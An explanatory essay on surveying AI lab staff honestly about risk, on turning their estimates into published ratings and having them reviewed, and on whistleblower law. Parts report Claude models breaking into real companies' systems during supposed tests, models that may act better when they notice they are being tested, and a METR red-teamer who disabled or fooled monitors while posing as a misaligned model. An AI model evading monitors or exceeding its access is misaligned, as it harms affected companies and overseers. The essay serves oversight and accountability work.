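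Höglinger and Jann also describe a review of studies from 1965 to 2000, most of which used interviewers or paper questionnaires. It found that randomised response was more accurate than direct questions on average, though results varied a lot. Most newer online studies have been disappointing. A lab that wants to try randomised response should probably do so in person, with real coins and a practice round, because staff may suspect that the company's website records the result of a virtual coin toss.

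The company should also add a check question whose true answer is no for everyone, such as "Have you worked here for 40 years?" With two coins, about 25% should say yes. If 40% of 200 people say yes, many of them are ignoring the instructions, and the company shouldn't rely on their answers about risk either.

### Reporting only a total

A list experiment estimates what share of staff hold a sensitive opinion without asking anyone to reveal their own. The organiser randomly divides staff into two groups, shows one group four harmless statements, and shows the other the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I put this risk above 10%". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the four-statement group averages 1.6 and the five-statement group averages 1.8, about 20% of staff agree with the sensitive statement, because the two groups should otherwise be alike.

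Rosenfeld and colleagues tried this in Mississippi too. They asked people how many things on a list they had done, such as talking about politics with their family. People given the short list averaged 1.54, and people whose list also included voting yes on the amendment averaged 2.11. The difference implies that 56% voted yes and 44% voted no. The true no vote was 65%. The method was still less biased than asking directly, and only about 2% of people declined to answer. But even with 1,352 respondents, the margin of error for the no vote ran from 31% to 57%.

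The totals also implied that a negative share of voters belonged to one of the possible types, which can't happen if people answer truthfully and treat the four shared items the same way on both lists. Adding the sensitive item may have changed how people answered the other four.

At a lab, a few of the other statements should conflict with each other, because someone who agrees with all five has revealed their view. Rosenfeld and colleagues listed both paying union dues and giving money to the Tea Party, a conservative movement, since few people do both. The statements should also be about things the lab can't look up. If they concern length of service or office location, the lab can subtract the ones it knows are true from a person's total.

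The list experiment requires even more people than the coin method. If individual totals typically vary by about one statement, the standard error is about 14 points with 200 staff and 47 points with 18. Reducing it to five points would take about 1,600 people, compared with roughly 360 for the coin method.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The forecasting scores for tournaments need an event that settles the question. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, proposed a score that needs only other people's answers. Under his "Bayesian truth serum", each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what percentage of respondents will choose each option. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

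score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together and takes a root. If 30% of people choose an answer and the average prediction was 15%, the answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69. An answer chosen less often than predicted gets a negative score. The full version also scores the predictions, so that people make them honestly.

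This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, illustrate it with people who exaggerate their tax deductions, who will think the practice more common than other people do. The same may apply to worried staff. Suppose those who put a risk above 10% expect 30% of their colleagues to agree, while the others expect only 11% to. Each group knows roughly what the other will predict, and works out its likely scores accordingly:

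| Respondent | Expects to say yes | Expects the average prediction to be | Score for yes | Score for no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 30% | 15% yes, 83% no | 0.69 | −0.17 |
| Not worried | 11% | 12% yes, 87% no | −0.09 | 0.02 |

Worried and unworried staff both expect to score best by telling the truth, even though the worried staff believe they are in the minority. Paying people for agreeing with the majority would instead encourage the worried staff to say no.

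For a worried person, honesty is worth 0.86 points. At $300 a point, that is $258, enough to outweigh the $200 cost of candour in the tournament example. A forecasting score would have had to pay over $14,000 a point to do the same. The truth serum can pay less because it rewards her for revealing a fairly common opinion, and the reward doesn't depend on a very rare event.

Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking people which names and terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. In one experiment with 133 people, the control group claimed to recognise 20% of the invented items. This rose to 42% when the researchers paid people 10 cents for every item they said they recognised. Under the truth serum it was 14%, with or without the 10 cents. In a later experiment, the researchers paid people according to their scores without explaining the scoring. People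 claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, apparently because they noticed that honest answers earned more.

The truth serum can't correct honest mistakes. More than half of the people surveyed with it still claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because it resembles "interjection".

### Why a close-knit lab is a hard case

Prelec's proof that honesty maximizes a respondent's expected score rests on assumptions that, as Weaver and Prelec acknowledge, real surveys won't fully meet. One is that there are enough respondents that no single person's choice much changes the share giving each answer. In their experiments the scores were fairly stable with between 10 and 36 people, but these were averages over many items, and a lab may have only one important question. Suppose 18 staff predict on average that 15% will say yes. If two of them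 say yes, each yes scores −0.30. If a third does too, each yes scores 0.11, so one colleague's answer decides whether the other two gain or lose.

The proof also assumes a shared prior: everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and updates them in the same way. But lab staff have talked to one another for years and may have learned different things about their colleagues' opinions. A safety researcher may already know that hardly anyone outside her team agrees with her, while an engineer may have no idea what the safety team thinks. The researcher then learns nothing new about her colleagues from her own opinion, so she has no reason to expect it to be surprisingly common.

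Colleagues can also collude more easily than strangers. Weaver and Prelec paid people for their answers but not for their predictions. Under that rule, if everyone in a lab agreed to answer no and to predict that 85% would answer no, each person would earn 0.16.

The formula can fail even without an agreement among staff, because it rewards honesty only if enough other people are honest. Suppose a worried researcher expects half of her worried colleagues to say no, while the average prediction stays at 15%. She then expects 15% to say yes, so answering yes would earn her nothing and answering no would earn about 0.02. There was a sign of this in the experiment, where the formula would have given people paid only to exaggerate higher scores for claiming to know the invented items than for denying it. A lab where most people already misstate their estimates could end up paying them to continue.

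### Psychologists' questionable practices

The best-known use of the truth serum on professionals was a survey of American academic psychologists that John, Loewenstein and Prelec published in 2012. They asked the psychologists whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, such as leaving out results. Of the 5,964 invited, 2,155 replied. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay individuals. They told one group that they would donate to charity for each respondent, and told the other that the donation would depend on how truthful the answers were. The second group got a link to Prelec's article but no details of the scoring.

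| Practice | Ordinary donation | Donation based on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive made the most difference for practices that people found hard to defend. But the rise in admissions of falsifying data did not pass the researchers' strict test for statistical significance. Only two of the ten differences did, those for early stopping and unexpected findings.

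*Questionable Research Practices Revisited* (Fiedler and Schwarz, 2015) argues that the survey made misconduct look far more common than it is. Some of the questions were ambiguous. A careful researcher who runs dozens of extra checks and can't publish them all might truthfully admit to leaving out measures. The survey also asked whether people had ever done something, which is a poor measure of how often they do it. If 60% of researchers have left out measures, each in a tenth of their studies, it happens in only 6% of studies. Fiedler and Schwarz asked 1,138 German psychologists clearer questions, including how often they did each thing, and got much lower figures.

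This criticism does not affect the comparison between the two American groups, since both answered the same questions. But some of the extra admissions could have been false, as could some of the additional cheats that the crosswise model found, and nobody could check. The evidence from invented items is stronger because the researchers knew the right answers.

A lab should word its own questions with the same care. If 70% of staff say they have "ever" reported a lower risk than they believed, some may be thinking of a single remark years ago. Asking whether they lowered their last estimate, or what share of this year's estimates they lowered, would be more useful.

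### Peer prediction

Peer prediction also pays people according to other people's answers. In the version that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the organiser turns each person's answer into a forecast of what another respondent will say, and pays the person according to how accurate that forecast is.

Suppose two people test the same model separately, and the organiser knows from earlier models that 30% of testers see a model hide an error. If one tester sees this, the chance that the other does too is 60%, and otherwise it is 17%. When a tester reports a hidden error, the organiser forecasts a 60% chance that the second tester will report one, and scores the first tester on that forecast. A tester who saw the error also believes the chance is 60%, so reporting it gives the best expected score. Under the logarithmic score, denying it would lower the tester's score by about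 0.46 points on average.

The organiser has to know these probabilities in advance, which the truth serum doesn't require. A lab could estimate them from past results for behaviour that many testers have looked for in many models, but it has no such record for beliefs about catastrophe. Two testers could also agree to report nothing, so they shouldn't know who their partner is.

### Asking what colleagues believe

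The simplest of these methods is to ask, "What percentage of your colleagues would privately put this risk above 10%?" A person can answer 30% without revealing their own view. If only 8% of staff say they put the risk above 10%, but the median guess about colleagues is 30%, the company should find out why. Worried staff may be hiding their views, or staff may be overestimating how worried everyone else is.

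John and colleagues used guesses like these to estimate how many psychologists had kept quiet. They asked the psychologists what percentage of those who had engaged in a practice would admit it, then divided the admission rate by that figure. If 10% of a lab's staff admit to a view, and they guess that 40% of the people who hold it would admit it, the estimate is 10/0.4, or 25%. If they guess 20% instead, the estimate doubles to 50%. For a few of the practices, the psychologists' answers produced estimates slightly above 100%.

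Fiedler and Schwarz suspect that such guesses are mostly crude impressions. They asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands how common the practices were across all hypothesis tests, which should have produced much lower figures than asking how many psychologists had ever used them. The students' answers were nearly the same as the original survey's admission rates.

Lab staff may know their colleagues better than psychologists know their whole profession, but they may all be basing their guesses on the same two outspoken people. A company can check how well staff know one another by also asking them to guess something it can measure, such as what share of their colleagues used the new model on more than five days last month. If those guesses are far off, the company shouldn't give much weight to the guesses about colleagues' beliefs.

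### Choosing by group size and question

The sizes below are rough, and all of these techniques are largely untested at AI labs.

| Respondents | Question | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | Any | A direct question through an outside custodian, plus one about colleagues |
| 100 or more | An opinion with a few fixed answers | Truth serum, if most staff are likely to be honest and few will compare notes |
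| 200 or more | A yes-or-no question that at least a third of the people concerned would lie about | Two coins, with a check question |
| 1,500 or more | The same, where people can't or won't use coins | List experiment |
| Several separate pairs | Whether a model behaved in a certain way | Peer prediction, if there are records from earlier models |

Group size matters less than whether people would lie. If 200 staff trust the custodian and only a tenth of the worried ones would deny their view, the direct question has the smaller expected error, and it also lets staff give an exact probability. The coin and list methods only show how many people's estimates are above or below a limit the company has chosen. With a limit of 10%, they would miss a rise in everyone's estimate from 1% to 9%.

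For a survey of 18 people, like the one about Claude Mythos Preview, only the question about colleagues is worth adding. It takes a minute to answer, and it might have shown whether anyone else shared the view of the five people who thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher.

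## Turning staff judgments into an official rating and having it reviewed

A survey of staff produces a list of numbers, but a company usually publishes a word such as "low". In between, a team summarises the answers, an officer chooses a rating and someone edits the text for the public. These steps can remove most of the information useful to readers, even if everyone involved is honest.

### From eleven answers to two words

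Suppose 11 staff estimate the chance that a model will cause a serious incident this year. Six say 0.1%, three say 1%, one says 5% and one says 30%. The median is 0.1%, the geometric mean is about 0.45% and the ordinary mean is 3.5%. If the company calls anything under 1% "very low" and anything from 1% to 5% "low", the rating will be "low" if it uses the ordinary mean and "very low" if it uses either of the others.

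Which average is best depends on why the estimates differ. If exactly one of the 11 people is right, and each is equally likely to be that person, the ordinary mean gives the correct probability. If the person who said 30% misread the question, the median is better because it ignores how far off they were. But the median would still be 0.1% if that person had said 90% after watching the model disable a security system.

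| Stage | What the next reader gets | What that reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | All 11 estimates, with reasons | Nothing |
| Team summary | "Median 0.1%, with one outlier" | The 5% answer, and how high the outlier was and why |
| Officer's decision | "Very low" | The number, and that anyone disagreed |
| Public report | "We assess the risk as very low" | How many people made the judgment |

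Labels are also hard to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code. If eight independent dangers each had a 0.9% chance, each would be "very low" on the scale above, but the chance of at least one occurring would be 7%.

Verbal estimates are also hard to multiply. Anthropic breaks the risk down into how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would do and what share of the harm would get past its defences. It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that widely affects its behaviour, and "somewhat likely" that the resulting harm would be mitigated. If the first phrase means anything from 0.1% to 5%, and the second means that 20% to 50% of the harm would remain, the product ranges from 0.02% to 2.5%, a factor of 125.

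People can approve the same phrase but mean different probabilities by it. In 1951 Sherman Kent's office, which wrote intelligence estimates for the US government, called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A company can avoid this confusion by publishing the range of probabilities that each label covers.

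### The Space Shuttle estimates

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. He wrote that the higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers.

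In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman describes asking three engineers and their manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center to write on slips of paper the probability that an engine failure would prevent a flight from being completed. Two of the engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it and listed the kinds of evidence he relied on. When Feynman pressed him for a number, he said 100% reliability, then "minus epsilon", and finally that epsilon was 1 in 100,000.

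This was a good way to ask, because everyone answered the same question in writing before hearing anyone else's answer. But four people are a very small sample, and they were estimating engine failures rather than the loss of a Shuttle. Feynman's wider range also drew on other sources, including a range safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate for such rockets slightly below 1 in 100.

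The engineers also disagreed with each other. Feynman reported that engineers at Marshall put the chance of engine failure at 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. The estimates may therefore have depended on employer as well as rank.

The managers' figure may have been a goal rather than an estimate. NASA argued in one document that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was necessarily very close to 1. Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. A lab could make the same mistake if its policy allowed it to release only low-risk models and staff then assumed that every model it had released was low-risk.

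The Shuttle flew 135 missions, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. The chance of losing at least two would have been 39% if the risk on each flight had been 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000. Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights, since a 2011 NASA analysis put the risk on each of the first nine at about 1 in 9.

### The night before the launch

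On the evening of 27 January, NASA held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made the Shuttle's booster rockets. Forecasters expected unusual cold, and Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted them to wait until April.

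Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior executive then told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided, without polling the engineers, to recommend a launch. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval did so without knowing that Thiokol had first advised against launching.

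The hierarchy mattered, since executives overruled the engineers and kept the disagreement from reaching the top. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that people at every level had gradually come to accept O-ring damage, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". Each time a flight returned safely with some damage, engineers and managers judged the next one an acceptable risk.

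Thiokol's charts were also poor evidence for the engineers' case. They concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both cold and warm weather, so the link to temperature was easy to miss. The commission later compared all the flights and found damage on all four launched below 65°F but on only three of the 20 launched in warmer weather.

These explanations call for different remedies. If managers silence engineers, a lab can let engineers report directly to the board. If the engineers themselves have grown used to a danger, they will reassure the board too, so the board also needs reviewers who haven't approved earlier models. If the evidence is badly presented, engineers and reviewers can both be wrong for the same reason. A lab should therefore show reviewers both the tests in which a model misbehaved and comparable tests in which it didn't.

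### Who decides at the labs

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz's (thezvi) discussion of the company's policy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also lists the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust among those who can veto big advances in capability. The Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors, can also request an outside review of a risk report. It did not request one for the August report, as Mowshowitz notes in a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

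Anthropic's internal reviewers, the Stress-Testing Team, see the passages that the company redacts from the public version. In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it also shows these passages to technical staff more broadly and asks reviewers whether each redaction is appropriate. People who know what the company removed can therefore object, but readers learn of an objection only if the company or a reviewer publishes it.

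Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The company records the group's recommendation and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. A disagreement between the group and the chief executive should therefore appear in the company's internal records, but the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing it.

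Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a corporate governance body to approve the safety case for a dangerous capability before general release. Meta's 2025 framework leaves the decision to senior leaders after an internal review. xAI's 2025 framework assigns particular risks to "risk owners". According to Mowshowitz, Elon Musk, the head of xAI, has said that the company has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety. If so, it is hard to know whose estimate would count as the company's.

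None of the five companies appears to promise to publish a dissenting reviewer's own words. Anthropic came closest in October 2025, when it published an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger alongside its pilot sabotage report. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that the internal reviewers and METR endorsed the overall rating but doubted some of the arguments for it. Readers can learn more from those doubts than from a bare statement that the reviewers agreed.

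### From "very low" to "low" at Anthropic

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. Axios attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The higher rating added a margin of caution to what the company's arguments supported.

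Mowshowitz agreed with the caution, but noticed another reason for the rating. Anthropic rated one component, the risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model, as "low". The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one component, so the overall rating had to be at least "low" even without extra caution. Readers can't tell from the published rating which reason led Anthropic to choose it.

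Many of the claims in the August report also depend on its first, which is that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour from the company's oversight. Anthropic acknowledged that these claims would fail if the first one did. Suppose five safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.001%. If they all rely on one assumption and fail only when it is wrong, and it has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance is 10%.

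The incidents gave some reason to doubt this assumption. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The company had missed the January incident for months, so the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence of safety than it had seemed in February.

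The August report also includes a review by Claude, the model family it assesses. According to Mowshowitz, the review raised the concern that Anthropic's training might influence its alignment test results, since the company knows what those tests measure. A model's approval of a report on its own safety offers little reassurance, because a misaligned model might approve it too. But readers can check a specific criticism against the evidence, whoever wrote it.

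Anthropic has also corrected its rating of the risk its models posed in February, from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had not considered the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but said it pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

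This correction revised an earlier estimate of a past risk, whereas the August misalignment rating covered newer models as well as new evidence. A chart showing only that both ratings moved from "very low" to "low" would hide this difference. Companies should keep the original rating visible, date each correction and state whether the models, the evidence or the meaning of the label has changed.

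### What METR could check

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments, with different amounts of access each time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts of its report with and without redactions and let METR interview staff. Anthropic revised its report in response to reviewers, though it said the later edits clarified the existing situation rather than adding new safeguards.

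METR saw five redacted passages and a draft of the internal review when preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the report separately and advised readers to use the first review, because it covered the report as METR had originally received it. If METR had published only the second review, readers couldn't have seen which weaknesses Anthropic had fixed after an outsider pointed them out.

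METR disagreed most about how well Anthropic's alignment tests would detect a problem. A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual, and METR had noticed some minor misbehaviour that the tests missed. METR recommended investigating this awareness and whether models disguise misaligned reasoning.

The misalignment section of the August report got a lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's monitoring also looked weaker in examples left out of the public version than in the public evidence.

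METR agreed with Anthropic's risk rating but for different reasons, which readers would miss if they saw only that it agreed. METR relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If the next model is more capable, METR's main reason for calling the risk low may no longer hold, even if Anthropic's tests give the same results.

| METR's review | What METR had | Its main doubt |
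|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Full drafts, other materials and interviews | Some of the arguments |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, early 2026 | Full report, other materials and the draft internal review | Whether the tests would detect misalignment |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal report only | Whether the evidence could rule out misalignment |
| Automated research section, November 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data | Whether the models had already crossed an early warning threshold |

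In all four of these reviews, METR agreed with the overall level of risk, as it did in METR (2026), its review of the February section that relied on the staff survey. The ratings may have been right, but reviewers who see a company's rating before forming their own may also start from it and adjust too little. METR could test this by asking a few of its researchers to estimate the risk from the evidence alone, before seeing the company's conclusion.

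A critique of a company's argument also depends on what the company chose to include. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR instead gathered much of its own evidence. It tested internal models at four companies and could read the models' chains of thought, the text in which they reason before answering. It considered whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm from inside a company. METR let the companies decide which non-public evidence it could publish, but gave them no editorial control.

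A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that this kind of attack would be very hard for current models. Such a test can show both that a safeguard is weak and that a model probably can't exploit the weakness yet. A reviewer who only reads the company's description of its monitors would find it much harder to reach either conclusion.

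### Redactions and the power to veto

Anthropic had the right to veto the October misalignment review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but didn't change its conclusions. The review was severely critical, so the veto right did not prevent bad news in this case. But if a company blocked a review entirely, the public might never know it existed, so published reviews alone can't show how often a veto matters.

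The terms have since changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in it and not to depend on it financially. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the team has six people with company hardware and office space, and Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis.

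The first results came out in November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

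The assessment also revealed how an estimate had changed between the private and public versions of the August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

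The missing uncertainty mattered because Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of progress. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. If such an estimate typically errs by 20% in either direction, there is about a 47% chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic believed the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which would reduce this chance, but "not yet" still suggests much more confidence than the private text did. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and it would have revealed no more about how the company trains its models.

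*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to hold Anthropic to account. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges wrote in September, before the new terms. But Anthropic can presumably still end the arrangement, and six people are a small team for a company of its size.

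METR's harsh October review is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. As a better safeguard, Cotra suggests that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they could check its judgment, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. The November redactions prevented most of this. If a company has a good reason to withhold evidence, it could let a second evaluator see the evidence and publish a separate conclusion.

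### A minimum record

A company should keep at least three things with every official rating and publish them unless it has a specific security reason not to. Here is how they might look for the 11 people in the earlier example:

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Full distribution of final answers | Six at 0.1%, three at 1%, one at 5%, one at 30%. The company invited 12 people, and one did not reply. |
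| Every changed answer, with the reason | 10% to 1%: "I had assumed the model could reach customer data." 0.1% to 5%: "I read the logs from last week's failed test." |
| Dissent statement | "I would rate this risk 'high'. The model got around the new monitor twice, and nobody has tested the repair." |

The distribution should include the exact question and the range each label covers, but no names or teams. If the officer uses an average, the record should include the type of average and whether the officer chose it before seeing the answers.

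The list of changes should cover the rating as well as individual estimates. If the drafting team proposes "low" and the officer chooses "very low", the officer should write down why. The same goes for edits that make a claim sound more certain, such as changing "plausibly above two" to "not yet two". An internal reviewer who has seen both versions can check that the list is complete.

The people who disagree should write the dissent statement themselves, because a manager's summary may leave out their best argument. In this example, 300 words would be enough. The company can remove details that would help an attacker, but it should mark each cut, and the dissenters should confirm that the remaining text still expresses their view. They can stay anonymous by sending the statement through the outside custodian. If they don't want the statement published, the company should still report how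 many people would have chosen a higher or lower rating.

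## Legal protection for staff and legal risk in written estimates

A company can keep a full record of its staff's estimates only if staff are willing to write them down and its lawyers are willing to store them. Laws against retaliation make it safer for employees to be candid. But a written estimate may turn up in court, which creates legal risk for the company and sometimes for the employee too.

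### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The law gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and killing someone.

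A developer may not punish covered employees for reporting that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists and report it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

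According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, all employees are protected when they report violations of SB 53, but only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk where no law has been broken. Both groups need an employment contract under California law. It is also unclear who counts as covered. An engineer who builds products but spends one day a month testing models for dangerous abilities might or might not qualify.

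The table applies the act to invented cases. The answers are based on the most likely reading of the text, since no court appears to have ruled on it yet.

| What the employee does | Does SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells the Attorney General that a model disabled its monitoring twice and could now attack a power grid | Probably |
| A product designer tells the Attorney General the same thing | Only if it also reveals a violation |
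| A safety researcher tells a manager that the chance of human extinction by 2036 is 10% | Doubtful, because this identifies no specific danger from the company's own activities |
| A safety researcher tells a manager that there is a 5% chance of an incident injuring 20 people | Probably not, because the harm is too small |
| Any employee tells the Attorney General that the company published "very low" although its staff's median estimate was 10% | Probably, as a report of a misleading statement |
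| A safety researcher gives any of these estimates to a journalist | No |

An outside custodian of survey answers isn't on the list of protected recipients either. A company that uses one should promise in writing to treat an answer to the custodian as if the employee had given it to a manager.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with anyone accused in it. This process suits employees who have seen something alarming, but does little for those who merely think the official risk estimate should be 3% rather than 1%.

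An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the kind of dispute where this would help. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. But even serious harm to children may not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so she might not have been able to use the easier standard of proof.

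The act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This makes internal estimates important evidence. If a company publicly called the risk "very low" because its specialists had studied the evidence and believed it was 2%, their written answers are probably its best defence, even if the true risk was 10%. If the specialists had written 10%, their answers would help the Attorney General instead.

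The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. The publicity from a case would probably hurt more than the fine.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, and the act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It will prohibit frontier developers from making false or misleading statements, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%,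 to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

A summary in the National Law Review describes a ban on retaliation, but it predates the amendment, so staff shouldn't rely on it. An older law, Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Unlike SB 53, it covers contractors, but a general forecast of extinction would probably not be specific enough under this law either.

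The European Union's fines are much larger. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them for breaches, including giving it misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

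The AI Act also extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. A reasonable suspicion that a breach is likely is enough. But a researcher who thinks a lawful model is too dangerous has no breach to report, and a researcher dismissed in San Francisco probably can't fight the dismissal under a European country's employment law.

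The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they comply, comes closer to protecting judgments. Under the code, signatories should not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, whether or not anyone has broken the law. The code also lists anonymous surveys in which staff report feeling comfortable raising concerns as one sign of a healthy risk culture. These surveys are useful, but they don't measure how large staff think the danger is. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

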